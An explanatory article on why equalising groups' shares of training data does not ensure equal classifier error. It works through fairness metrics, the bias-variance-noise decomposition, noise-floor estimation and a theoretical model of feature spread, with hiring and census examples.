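# Why balancing group representation in training data does not guarantee fair classifier outcomes

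## What are balanced data and fair outcomes?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as job applicants into those likely to succeed and those likely to fail, using a rule derived from past examples. If one group of people supplies only a small share of those examples, the rule may fit that group badly and make more mistakes about it than about others. Developers often respond by balancing the training data so that every group supplies the same number of examples. This sometimes works, but in other cases a large gap in error rates remains, because equal numbers do not make two groups equally varied or equally predictable, and do not guarantee that one rule suits both.

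### Training and testing a classifier

Suppose a large employer has records of 10,000 people who entered its training programme. Each record contains features, which are the facts available on the day of application (test scores, years of experience, qualifications). It also contains a label, which records whether the trainee later completed the course or dropped out. The majority group, A, accounts for 9,000 records, and the minority group, B, for 1,000. The employer wants a classifier that uses an applicant's features to predict whether that person will complete the course.

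To build a classifier, a developer chooses a type of model, such as a weighted sum of the features with a pass mark, and runs a procedure that looks for the weights with the lowest average error on the 10,000 records. Strictly, this procedure, called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss, where loss is a number that grows as a prediction moves away from the label. Each record counts equally in the average, whichever group it comes from, which is why people worry about how many records each group has. Suppose a small change to the weights corrects 100 mistakes about A and creates 90 new ones about B. The total falls by ten, so training favours the change, although it lowers A's error by only 1.1 percentage points and raises B's by nine.

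A classifier usually does better on the records it learned from than on new people, so developers test it on cases kept out of training. To assess fairness, they must also count the mistakes separately for each group. Group error is the rate at which the classifier is wrong on new members of one group, and the error gap is the difference between two groups' errors. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the overall error as an average of the group errors, weighted by each group's share of the population. The overall error can therefore be low even when the classifier is often wrong about a small group. If the employer's classifier is wrong about 8% of new applicants from A and 14% from B, and 90% of applicants belong to A, the overall error is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 14% = 8.6%. If B's error doubled to 28%, the overall error would rise only to 10%.

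In everyday use, "representation" can mean either of two fractions that Rolf and colleagues distinguish. Group share, which they call the allocation, is the fraction of the training set that comes from a group. Population share is the fraction of the people the classifier will serve who belong to that group. B's group share in the employer's records is 10%. If the employer opens a site where 40% of applicants belong to B, the population share there is 40%, but the group share in the old records is still 10%. A developer with enough money and access can choose the group share, and Rolf and colleagues treat it as a design decision, like the choice of model. They concede that the number of records is an imperfect proxy for representation, since a dataset can include a group but record its circumstances badly.

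### Three things called balance

"Balanced data", without qualification, means a training set in which every group has the same share. The employer can balance its data in several ways, which leave B with very different amounts of data.

| Training set | Records from A | Records from B | B's group share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Discard 8,000 records from A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
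| Replace 4,000 records from A with new ones from B | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Collect 8,000 new records from B | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% |

Discarding records is easy, but it adds no information about B. The employer could also keep all 10,000 records and count each one from B nine times in the loss, a technique called reweighting. The two groups then have equal total weight in the loss, but the data on B still come from the same 1,000 people.

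"Balanced" can also mean that each group's share of the data matches its share of the population, which statisticians would call a representative sample. This is incompatible with equal shares when one group is a minority, since a training set that mirrors a population split 90 to 10 cannot also be split 50 to 50. A representative sample can still contain little data on a small group. *Representation Bias in Data*, a survey by Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 60, of whom pregnant people might make up 5%. Even a perfectly random sample of 10,000 adults would include only about 500 who are pregnant, so a model would have much less data to learn from about them than about everyone else.

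Balance can also refer to labels. The base rate of a group is the fraction of its members whose true label is positive, here the fraction who complete the course. Suppose 80% of A's trainees completed it and 60% of B's. A random draw of 1,000 records from each group balances the groups but contains about 800 completions from A and 600 from B. To equalise the label proportions within each group as well, the employer might keep 400 completions and 400 dropouts from each. Only 400 of B's trainees dropped out, so this even split can use no more than 800 records per group, leaving 1,600 of the original 10,000. Whether this helps depends on why the base rates differ, which is a question about the groups' labelling rules, the true relations between features and correct labels.

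### Measures of a fair outcome

There is no single agreed measure of fairness, and the same classifier can be fair by one common measure and unfair by another. Suppose the employer tests its classifier on 1,000 new people from each group, all of whom took the course, so their actual outcomes can be compared with the classifier's predictions.

| Test result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the course | 800 | 600 |
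| Completers whom the classifier would admit | 760 | 540 |
| People who dropped out | 200 | 400 |
| Dropouts whom the classifier would admit | 40 | 80 |
| False negative rate | 5% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Group error | 8% | 14% |
| Selection rate | 80% | 62% |

Equal accuracy requires the same group error in both groups, but the classifier's group errors differ by six points. A false negative is a person whom the classifier would turn away but who would have completed the course. The false negative rate is the proportion of completers who would be turned away, and it is twice as high in B as in A. A false positive is a person whom the classifier would admit but who then drops out. The false positive rate is the proportion of dropouts who would be admitted, and it is the same in both groups. Equalized odds, in the standard terminology that Shahbazi and colleagues use,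 requires both rates to match across groups, while equal opportunity requires a match only among people whose true label is positive. The employer's classifier meets neither condition because its false negative rates differ.

The selection rate is the fraction of a group that receives the favourable prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Equal selection rates are called statistical parity. A perfect classifier would violate statistical parity here, because it would admit 80% of A and 60% of B. Equal accuracy can also hide differences in how a classifier treats two groups. Both can have a 10% error rate when nearly all the errors are wrongful rejections in one group and wrongful admissions in the other, and these errors do not harm applicants equally. Nor does equality on a measure ensure that the classifier works well for either group, since a developer can close a gap by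 making the classifier worse for A.

### Two meanings of disparate impact

In US employment law, disparate impact refers to a selection practice that produces unequal outcomes for different groups, whatever the employer intended. Guidelines from 1978 contain a rule of thumb for detecting it, called the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, 2024). In the example, the selection rates are 62% and 80%, so the lower rate is 77.5% of the higher one, just under the threshold. Smaller differences can also count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they are based on only a few applicants. An employer can also defend a procedure by validating it, which means showing that it is related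 to job performance.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on June 9, 2026 that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. By October, the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Disparate-impact liability remains under Title VII and state and local laws, as HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) explains, though federal agencies may change what they enforce.

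Machine-learning researchers have also used the term "disparate impact" for a ratio of accuracies. In *Bias-inducing geometries*, Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022) work out mathematically how a simple classifier behaves on artificial data from two groups, and much of the theoretical case against relying on balance comes from their model. They define disparate impact as the classifier's accuracy on one group divided by its accuracy on the other, and describe it as a machine-learning analogue of the 80% rule. "Accuracy ratio" is a plainer name for this quantity and avoids confusion with the legal term, which concerns selection rates.

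The substitution matters because a classifier can pass an 80% test on accuracy and fail the legal comparison, or the reverse. The employer's classifier has an accuracy ratio above 0.8 (86% to 92%, or 0.93), but its selection ratio is below 0.8. A perfect classifier would have an accuracy ratio of 1 and a selection ratio of 0.75. If the employer instead kept its classifier for A and selected 80% of B by lottery, the selection rates would be equal, but accuracy on B would drop to 56%, for an accuracy ratio of 0.61.

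An 80% threshold is also lenient when the classifier is accurate. Error rates of 2% in one group and 20% in the other give an accuracy ratio of 0.82, which passes, although the second group's error rate is ten times as high. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues caution that the ratio alone cannot give a full picture of unfairness, and they compare it with other measures.

### Two meanings of variance

"Variance" also has two meanings in this literature. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues use group variance to mean how widely a group's features vary around their average, which is more clearly called feature spread. If most of A's trainees come from the same few colleges and score close to 70 on the entry test, while B's come from many backgrounds and score anywhere from 40 to 95, B has the larger feature spread. Feature spread is a property of the applicants and doesn't depend on whether anyone trains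 a classifier.

Estimation variance is a property of the learning process: the amount by which predictions change from one training sample to another of the same size. If the employer drew a second set of 10,000 records from the same population and trained again, the weights would come out slightly different, and some applicants near the pass mark would move from admission to rejection or back. Rolf and colleagues warn that heavily reweighting a severely under-represented group can give an estimator high variance. A few records then carry so much weight that the result depends on which people happened to be in the sample.

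More data usually reduce estimation variance but don't change feature spread. Another 8,000 records from B would only give a more precise estimate of how varied B's applicants are. Confusing the two can therefore make a lasting difference between groups look like a shortage of records.

### Why people expect balance to work

Much of the confidence in better-balanced data goes back to *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of three commercial programs that classify a photographed face as male or female. Existing public test sets had too few darker-skinned people to be of much use. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience, while darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4%. So Buolamwini and Gebru assembled their own set, with 21.3% darker-skinned women, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European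 countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The program with the worst result had an accuracy ratio of about 0.66 between the two groups.

In a follow-up audit, *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) compared the three companies from the first audit with two it had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. They found that IBM, Microsoft and Face++ had all responded with updates within seven months of the first audit, and that their errors on darker-skinned women had fallen. Amazon and Kairos misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, respectively. Rolf and colleagues attribute the improvement to additional data that companies collected selectively for the groups in question, and note that overall accuracy often rose as well.

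This is good evidence that a large gap can shrink quickly and that new data can help. It is weaker evidence that equal shares themselves shrink the gap. The skewed percentages in the first audit describe public test sets, and the vendors' own training sets may have had a different mix. Adding photographs of darker-skinned women also raises both the group's share of the data and its number of examples, so the vendors' experience cannot show which of the two reduced the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru also point out that default camera settings suit lighter skin and that a badly exposed face is harder to analyse, which is a separate problem from the group mix.

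Giving every group the same share of the training set does not guarantee that a classifier will be equally accurate for every group, although such successes can suggest that it does. Balancing may narrow an error gap, and in some settings may close it.

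## Which parts of a group's error can equal numbers change?

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) expresses each group's error as the sum of noise, bias and variance. Noise is error that arises because the features do not settle the outcome. Bias arises because the type of model cannot represent the right rule, and variance because the training sample happened to be misleading. Training on equal numbers from each group can change the bias and variance but not the noise, and it does not necessarily make the bias or the variance equal across groups.

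### How the decomposition works

Suppose the employer trained many classifiers, each on a fresh set of 10,000 records. Chen and colleagues define the main prediction for each applicant as the one most classifiers make. The optimal prediction is whichever outcome is more likely given the applicant's features.

Noise is the probability that the optimal prediction is wrong. If 70% of people with the same features complete the course, the optimal prediction for them is completion and the noise is 30%. A group's noise floor is its average noise, the error that remains even with the best predictor that uses the available features.

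Model bias is 0 for an applicant if the main prediction matches the optimal one, and 1 if it doesn't. It often arises when a model is too simple. For example, a straight-line rule can approximate a curved relation well over a narrow range of test scores but badly outside it. If most of group A's scores lie inside that range and most of group B's lie outside, B has more model bias.

Estimation variance is the fraction of the classifiers whose prediction differs from the main prediction. If 90 of 100 classifiers predict that an applicant will complete the course and 10 predict dropout, the variance for that applicant is 10%.

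Averaging each quantity over the members of a group gives the decomposition:

group error = noise + model bias + estimation variance

error gap = | difference in noise + difference in model bias + difference in estimation variance |

The group error in this formula is an average over possible training sets. An employer with only one set can approximate that average by repeatedly resampling its own records.

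The vertical bars denote the absolute value of the total difference, so differences in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose A has 5% noise and 10% variance, B has 12% noise and 3% variance, and neither has any model bias. Both groups then have 15% error, so the gap is zero. More data on A would reduce its variance and open a gap, although nobody in B would be worse off.

### Why variance sometimes lowers the error

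The simple sum holds for squared error, which measures how far a numerical prediction is from the true value. A classifier's prediction is either right or wrong, so Chen and colleagues use a weighted version of the sum from Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2000). The sum needs weights because disagreement among classifiers increases error only when the majority is right. The table compares two applicants with different features but the same chance of completing the course.

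| | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing the course | 70% | 70% |
| Classifiers that predict completion | 90% | 20% |
| Main prediction | Completion | Dropout |
| Noise | 30% | 30% |
| Model bias | 0 | 1 |
| Estimation variance | 10% | 20% |
| Average error | 34% | 62% |
| Error if all classifiers made the main prediction | 30% | 70% |

For Applicant 1, the majority makes the optimal prediction, so the dissenting classifiers raise the average error from 30% to 34%. For Applicant 2, the majority makes the worse prediction, so the dissenters lower the error from 70% to 62%. The formula therefore adds variance where the main prediction is optimal and subtracts it where it isn't. If extra records make the worse prediction more consistent without correcting it, they increase the error.

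Noise also has a weight, because a classifier that departs from the optimal prediction is sometimes right by luck. Applicant 2 has a 30% chance of dropping out, after all. The weight depends on how often the classifiers make the optimal prediction, so the noise term in the formula changes with the model even though the noise itself doesn't. The same terms can be rearranged to keep the noise floor whole:

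average error = noise + (1 − 2 × noise) × chance of departing from the optimal prediction

For Applicant 2, this gives 30% + 0.4 × 80% = 62%. Noise is never above 50%, so the second term is never negative. No classifier using these features can therefore have an expected error below the noise floor, however many records it is trained on.

The division of error into bias and variance depends partly on how they are defined. *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, an earlier paper on right-or-wrong loss, proposes an alternative decomposition in which variance cannot be negative. Two analysts using different definitions could therefore attribute different amounts of the same classifier's error to variance.

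### What a group's sample size changes

Noise depends on the people and on the features the employer records about them. If 30% of applicants with a given profile drop out for reasons that no feature captures, that share will be the same whether the training set contains a thousand such people or a million.

A larger sample helps most directly by reducing estimation variance. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) identifies variance across trained models as a significant source of error in fair classification. For some people, the variance was so large that the decision was effectively arbitrary, since a different training sample could easily have reversed it.

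Each group's share of the training data influences which group's rule a rigid model approximates. Training on the employer's original records favoured a change that corrected 100 mistakes about A and created 90 about B. With 5,000 records from each group and the same rates of improvement and harm, the change would correct about 56 mistakes about A and create 450 about B, so training would reject it. Balancing can therefore lower the error for B while somewhat raising it for A. However, more records don't make the model more flexible, so it is no better at representing both groups at once.

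Equal sample sizes do not guarantee equal variance either. Chen and colleagues point out that variance can differ between groups because their features differ in spread, as well as because their sample sizes differ, especially when the model is flexible. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, work out how this happens when a linear regression uses one set of weights to predict a number for two groups. Both groups share any error in the estimated weights, but it increases prediction error more in a group whose features vary more. They conclude that equal representation and equal exposure to estimation losses are different objectives.

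In one version of their model, the developer already knows how each group's features vary and needs to learn only how the features predict the outcome. If the features vary in the same way in both groups, both have the same expected loss from estimation, even when one supplies many more records. Unequal numbers then don't cause unequal variance, so making the numbers equal would not remove a gap in error.

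In a shared model, randomness in one group's labels also affects predictions for the other group. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, analyse ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. In their formula, the variance of the predictions for each group depends partly on the label noise in both. If A's completion records are erratic, predictions about B can become less stable too. Their theory also reproduces an earlier finding that training one model on two equally large groups can produce a wider gap in error between them than training a separate model for each.

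### What happens when the noise differs

Suppose the employer balances its data with 5,000 records from each group and knows the sources of the remaining mistakes. Each figure below is the amount a source adds to the group's error, with the weights already included.

| Source of error | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 5% | 12% |
| Model bias | 1% | 2% |
| Estimation variance | 3% | 3% |
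| Group error | 9% | 17% |

Of the gap of eight percentage points, seven come from noise, one from model bias and none from variance. If new records eliminated all of B's variance and changed nothing else, B's error would fall to 14%, still five points above A's. If they eliminated the variance in both groups, the errors would be 6% for A and 14% for B, and the gap would still be eight points. If the model also had no bias, the errors would be 5% and 12%.

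Chen and colleagues state the general result as Proposition 1. If the noise differs between two groups, no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it uses additional information or has more bias or variance than the optimal classifier. For the gap to be zero, differences in bias and variance must exactly offset the difference in noise. The optimal classifier has no bias or variance to offset it, so a model that closes the gap without additional information must have some. In the example, B's error cannot fall below 12%, so equality requires an error of at least 12% for A too, seven points above A's minimum.

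The gap can still shrink without harming anyone. The proposition compares a model with the optimal classifier, and real classifiers usually have some bias and variance left to remove. If the employer removed all the bias and variance from B's error and left A's unchanged, the errors would be 9% and 12%, and the gap would fall from eight points to three.

The noise floor limits the overall error rate, but it does not limit false negatives or false positives in the same way. The employer could reduce B's false negative rate to zero by admitting everyone in B, but this would cause many more false positives. Proposition 1 still covers this case, because admitting people whom the optimal classifier would reject counts as added bias.

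Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They consider several ways groups can differ, such as in their features, how often the outcome occurs, or how the features relate to the outcome. Optimal prediction does not guarantee equal average performance across groups in any of these settings. This is true even with arbitrarily large and representative datasets, so they warn against treating unequal performance by itself as proof that a model is unfair.

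### Three studies from 2018

Chen and colleagues looked for these sources of error in data on income, hospital deaths and book reviews. In each case they trained models on samples of increasing size and fitted a learning curve, which plots a group's error against the number of training examples. They then extended the curves to estimate each group's error with more data.

The income study used census records on 32,561 adults, 67% of them men. The task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, as about 30% of the men and 10% of the women did. The main model, a random forest, combined the votes of many decision trees and did not use gender as a feature. It missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. It also wrongly classified 11.1% of the lower-earning men as high earners, compared with 3.3% of the lower-earning women. Overall, the model had a higher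 error rate for men, although they were the majority.

Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, without balancing the groups, shrank the gap in false negative rates by 40%. But the fitted curves suggested that a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data from the same population. For false positives, the projected gap was about eight points, almost the same as in the full dataset. Model bias may contribute to these remaining gaps along with noise, because unlimited data would remove neither.

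For the hospital study, Chen and colleagues used clinical notes on 25,879 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital. They predicted which patients would die in hospital from notes written in the first 48 hours of their stay. The model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, with features based on the 10,000 most common words. White patients made up about 71% of the data, but the model had the lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up about 3%. It had the highest error for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other", who made up about 15%. Group size cannot explain this ranking, because there were 22 times as many white patients as Hispanic patients.

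Differences in death rates do not fully explain the gaps in error rates either. Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but very different error rates. More training data narrowed some gaps between groups, but not all. Among patients whose notes mentioned cancer, error rates ranged from about 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for the "Other" group. Chen and colleagues estimated that more records would not reduce the error for cancer patients and recommended collecting more features about them instead.

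The book-review study offers the most encouraging evidence for changing the group mix. A random forest used the text of 13,244 Goodreads reviews, 18% of them about books by women, to predict each review's rating from one to five stars. The mean squared error was 0.358 for reviews of women's books and 0.224 for reviews of men's. The fitted curves for the two groups approached almost the same value, which suggests that the gap came from bias or variance and that suitable data might remove it.

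To test this, Chen and colleagues, this time using linear regression, fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number for women's books from 10% of that figure to 100%. As the numbers approached equality, the error for women's books fell far below the error for men's, reversing the original gap. The test left out most of the available reviews of men's books, so it does not show that the gap would close at the same ratio if all of them were kept.

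The extra records in these studies came from the same source as the original ones, which is often impossible in practice. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026), a follow-up by one of the 2018 researchers, combined intensive-care records from different hospitals. It found no statistically significant relationship between the change in an ethnic group's share and the change in accuracy for that group. Records from another hospital can reduce variance, but they can also add bias if its patients differ from the ones the model will serve.

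### Why the noise floor is hard to estimate

To tell whether more data will close a gap, a developer needs to know how much of the gap is noise. Variance is relatively easy to estimate by retraining the model on different samples and counting how often its predictions change. Noise is harder to estimate, because measuring it directly would require seeing how often outcomes differ among many people with identical features. In the income data, which has 105 features, many people have no exact match, and each person has only one recorded outcome.

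Estimates therefore rely on assumptions about how outcomes vary among similar people, and different assumptions can produce very different answers. For the income data, a method based on each person's nearest neighbours put the noise floor between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. Another method, based on a measure of the distance between high and low earners, put it between 0.1% and 4% for men and between 0.1% and 2.7% for women. The ranges do not overlap for either group, so at least one method must be wrong about each. Both methods and a third gave men the higher upper limit, so the evidence that men's incomes were noisier is stronger than the evidence for how much noisier they were.

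Extending a learning curve to unlimited data is also unreliable. At practical sample sizes, most of the curve's shape reflects the part of the error that is still falling, so it is weak evidence of where the error will stop. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this difficulty with artificial data whose noise they had set themselves. The book-review curves levelled off at a squared error of about 0.001, which would mean that enough reviews would let a model infer star ratings almost perfectly from the text. That seems unlikely, because people who write similar reviews can choose different ratings.

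#### Mistaking bias for noise

Some models estimate the noise in outcomes by learning how far outcomes typically fall from their predictions. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) explains why this can overestimate the noise. If the model is consistently wrong about some people, its noise estimate includes those errors along with the natural variation in outcomes. A developer could then conclude that B is inherently unpredictable when a better model would predict its outcomes well.

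Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) reports that estimates of noise and of model uncertainty are often strongly correlated, which makes them hard to separate. It also proves that, under a condition it calls epistemic calibration, an estimate of a model's uncertainty cannot include the model's bias. But it argues that such estimates can still be trustworthy for particular cases, even if no method can measure all of a model's uncertainty.

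*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler division. One part is the discrimination inherent in the data, measured by the best performance any model could achieve under a fairness constraint. The other part comes from choices made during model development, and is measured by the distance between an actual model and that limit. On standard datasets, existing fairness methods removed most of the discrimination due to model development, but they did less well when values were missing from the data. A developer can use this division to see how much room for improvement there is, but not to decide whether to change the model or collect more records, because it does not separate bias from variance.

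#### Estimates from soft labels

A newer approach uses soft labels, which give the probability that each case is positive instead of a plain yes or no. If three applicants have completion probabilities of 90%, 70% and 40%, the optimal predictions for them will be wrong 10%, 30% and 40% of the time. The average of these error rates, about 27%, is their noise floor. Averaging separately for A and B would give a floor for each group without using their features.

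Accurate probabilities are hard to get. For images, researchers can ask many people to label the same picture and use the fraction who say yes. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that having a limited number of labels makes the estimate of the lowest achievable error too low on average, but often only slightly. For a standard set of 10,000 images with about 50 labels each, the paper proves that the shortfall is at most 0.28 percentage points. The previous guarantee allowed for an error of up to 56 points.

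That guarantee assumes the labellers' answers reflect the true probabilities. In the same image set, the original labels came from full-size pictures, but the soft labels came from people who saw shrunken versions, which were harder to recognise. The resulting estimate of the noise floor was higher than the error rate of an existing image classifier, which is impossible for a true floor.

A model's probabilities can give the wrong noise floor even when they are calibrated. Calibrated means that, for example, 70% of the people given a probability of 70% have a positive outcome. Suppose a model gives everyone in A an 80% chance of completing the course and everyone in B a 60% chance, matching the two groups' completion rates. These probabilities are calibrated, but they ignore all differences within each group. They imply noise floors of 20% and 40%, even though the employer's original classifier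 had errors of only 8% and 14%. Ushio and colleagues prove that an adjustment called isotonic calibration can recover the correct floor as the data grow, provided that the original scores rank people in the right order.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, extend the method to classifiers that must satisfy a fairness constraint. They estimate the lowest possible error when groups must have equal, or nearly equal, selection rates or false negative rates. The best classifier under either constraint uses a different probability cut-off for each group instead of 50% for everyone. The increase in error comes from moving away from the optimal classifier, as Proposition 1 requires, but Sharma and colleagues do not calculate how much error increases when groups must have equal error rates.

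They tested the method on the same income dataset that Chen and colleagues had used. Nearly all the existing fairness algorithms they compared had errors above the estimated minimum, which suggests that those algorithms could still improve. But the mathematical guarantees assume accurate probabilities, and the soft labels for this test came from a logistic regression. If its probabilities were less accurate for one group than the other, the estimated minimum could be wrong. The employer would face the same problem, because each trainee either completes the course or drops out, and nobody can observe the same person taking it 50 times.

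## Why can a more varied group do worse at equal numbers?

Two groups of equal size can have different estimation variance because their features differ in spread. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues show how this can affect accuracy in a mathematical model where one classifier learns from two artificial groups. If the groups have the same spread and are otherwise alike, equal shares of the training data give equal accuracy, but if one group is more varied, the classifier can make more errors on it. The effect depends on where each group lies relative to the boundary between positive and negative labels, and in some settings the classifier is more accurate on the more varied group.

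### Two clouds and one classifier

The model represents each person as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Each group forms a cloud of points, and the centres of the two clouds lie on opposite sides of the origin. Within a cloud, each feature varies independently and follows a bell curve with the same variance. Feature spread here means the square root of that variance, so a group with four times the variance has twice the spread. The clouds overlap so much that they are hard to tell apart.

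Each group has its own labelling rule, which gives a positive label if a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. The boundary is the set of points where the sum equals the threshold. Nothing else affects the labels, so the noise floor is zero if both groups follow the same rule.

A developer then trains one logistic regression on examples from both groups, with a penalty on large weights. The classifier has the same form as the labelling rules, so it can represent the right rule if both groups follow the same one. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues identify six quantities that can make the classifier more accurate for one group than for the other.

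| Source of bias | Symbol | Meaning in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Group share | ρ | Fraction of the training examples that come from one group |
| Group variance | Δ | How widely a group's features vary around its centre |
| Label frequencies | b | Thresholds in the labelling rules, which shift the base rates |
| Group-label correlation | m | How far a group's position pushes its members towards one label |
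| Similarity of rules | q | How closely the two groups' labelling rules agree |
| Dataset size | α | Number of examples divided by number of features |

The main results on spread may not apply to datasets with many more examples than features. They assume half as many examples as features, which can happen with images or genetic data. If the employer recorded 20 features about each of its 10,000 trainees, it would have 500 examples per feature.

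### How the model yields each group's accuracy

If the numbers of examples and features both grow very large while their ratio stays fixed, nearly every training set gives the same accuracy. A few numbers then describe the classifier, including the size of its weights and how closely they align with each group's true weights. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues derive equations for these numbers and use them to calculate the classifier's accuracy on each group.

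They obtain the equations with the replica method from statistical physics. This requires averaging a logarithm over all possible training sets, which is hard to do directly. Because (x^r − 1)/r approaches log x as r approaches zero, they can work with the average of x^r instead. When r is a whole number, x^r describes r copies of the classifier that learn from the same data, and its average is easier to calculate. They treat the copies as interchangeable, solve the problem for r copies and then let r shrink to zero.

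The step from whole numbers to zero is not rigorous, so Sarao Mannelli and colleagues compared their predictions with simulated classifiers and found that the accuracies matched. Mathematicians have also proved several results that physicists first obtained by taking this step.

They also looked for similar behaviour in real data. They took 20,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and divided them by whether the person wore lipstick. They trained logistic regressions to predict wavy hair from features that an existing image network had extracted. Under-representing one group created a gap in error between the groups. A US survey of medical spending, with the groups divided by age, gave similar results.

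These tests varied the groups' shares but not their spreads, so they provide little direct support for the results on spread. The researchers also chose wavy hair partly because its error curves were symmetric. For other attributes, the share at which the two groups had equal errors varied widely.

### Equal shares with equal and unequal spread

Suppose the two clouds have the same spread, follow the same rule and have centres equally far from the boundary on opposite sides. Reversing the sign of every feature and label would then turn each group into the other. If the groups have unequal shares of the training data, the classifier can be less accurate for the smaller group, even though a single rule is right for everyone. Balancing the shares closes this gap completely, because the symmetry then makes the classifier equally accurate for both groups.

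When Sarao Mannelli and colleagues kept the groups' shares of the training data equal but gave the groups different variances, the classifier was less accurate on the more varied group. They conclude that "balancing the group relative representation does not guarantee a fair training outcome".

In a repeat of the calculation, one group supplied only 10% of the examples. The classifier could still be more accurate for that group if its examples were tightly clustered and the other group's were widely spread. With 1,000 features, such a training set would contain 50 examples from the smaller group and 450 from the larger one.

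Part of the tighter group's advantage comes from its more uniform labels. In these calculations, each group's centre was 0.5 from the boundary. About 64% of a group's members fall on the same side of the boundary as its centre if the variance is 2, and about 94% do if it is 0.1. Giving everyone in the tighter group the same label would therefore be right about 94% of the time. Reducing the spread also makes the features more uniform, and the calculations do not separate the two effects.

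More data can remove this kind of gap. Because the groups share a rule and the labels have no noise, a classifier with enough examples can learn the rule and be accurate for everyone. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues attribute gaps under a shared rule to overfitting, or fitting accidental patterns in the training set. In calculations with equal spreads and unequal shares, larger datasets reduced the range of conditions in which the accuracy ratio fell below 0.8.

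### When spread makes no difference

The paper's equation 4 gives each group's accuracy and shows when spread matters. It is equivalent to comparing two scores for a random member of a group:

true score = spread × z + true offset

learned score = spread × (R × z + √(Q − R²) × u) + learned offset

A positive score means a positive label, and the classifier is wrong when the scores have opposite signs. Each offset combines the group's centre with the rule's threshold. The numbers z and u are independent draws from a standard bell curve that describe where the person lies relative to the centre. Q measures the size of the learned weights, and R measures how closely they align with the true weights.

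If both offsets are zero, the spread only scales each score by a positive number, so it cannot change the score's sign. The group's error is then the angle between the true and learned boundaries divided by 180 degrees. A learned boundary that is 36 degrees off gives an error of 20%, whether the group is tightly clustered or widely spread.

Now suppose both groups have true offsets of zero and share a labelling rule. By symmetry, the learned offsets are also zero in the model's large-sample limit. R is the same for both groups because they have the same true weights, so their errors are equal whatever their spreads and shares. Spread may affect how well the classifier learns the shared rule, but any mistake in the rule affects both groups equally.

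Unequal spread therefore produces unequal accuracy only when something else is also present, such as a group centre away from the decision boundary, a misplaced threshold or labelling rules that differ between groups.

### A one-feature example

Suppose the employer uses a single test score, rescaled so that applicants above 0 will complete the course and those below 0 will drop out. The classifier has learned a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0, so it is wrong about everyone who scores between 0 and 0.2 and right about everyone else. The table gives the group error for groups whose scores follow bell curves with different averages and spreads.

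| Feature spread | Error if the group's average is 1 | Error if the group's average is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.07% | 28.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 15.5% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 4.0% |

If the average is 1 and the spread is 0.25, hardly anyone scores as low as 0.2, so the wrong threshold causes few errors. A wider spread puts more people between 0 and 0.2, and the error peaks at about 5.4% when the spread is 0.9. Beyond that, the scores are so scattered that fewer people fall in this range. If the average is 0, the group with the smallest spread has the highest error because so many of its members score close to the boundary.

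The same threshold can therefore produce a higher error for either group. Suppose both groups average 1. B has the higher error if A's spread is 0.5 and B's is 1, but A has the higher error if A's spread is 1 and B's is 2. A group's error depends on how many of its members lie where the learned and true rules disagree, which spread only partly determines.

The example keeps the learned threshold fixed. In practice, changing the groups' spreads or shares could also change the threshold that the classifier learns.

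### Equal numbers and estimation error in regression

Spread has a more direct effect when a model predicts a number, because the size of each mistake counts. Suppose the employer predicts trainees' exam marks from one feature, which averages zero in each group, and the same true weight applies to everyone. If the learned weight is wrong by e, this error in the weight shifts the prediction for a person with feature value x by e × x. The resulting squared error is e² × x², which averages to e² times the feature's variance within a group. If B has four times the feature variance of A, the error in the weight adds four times as much average squared error for B.

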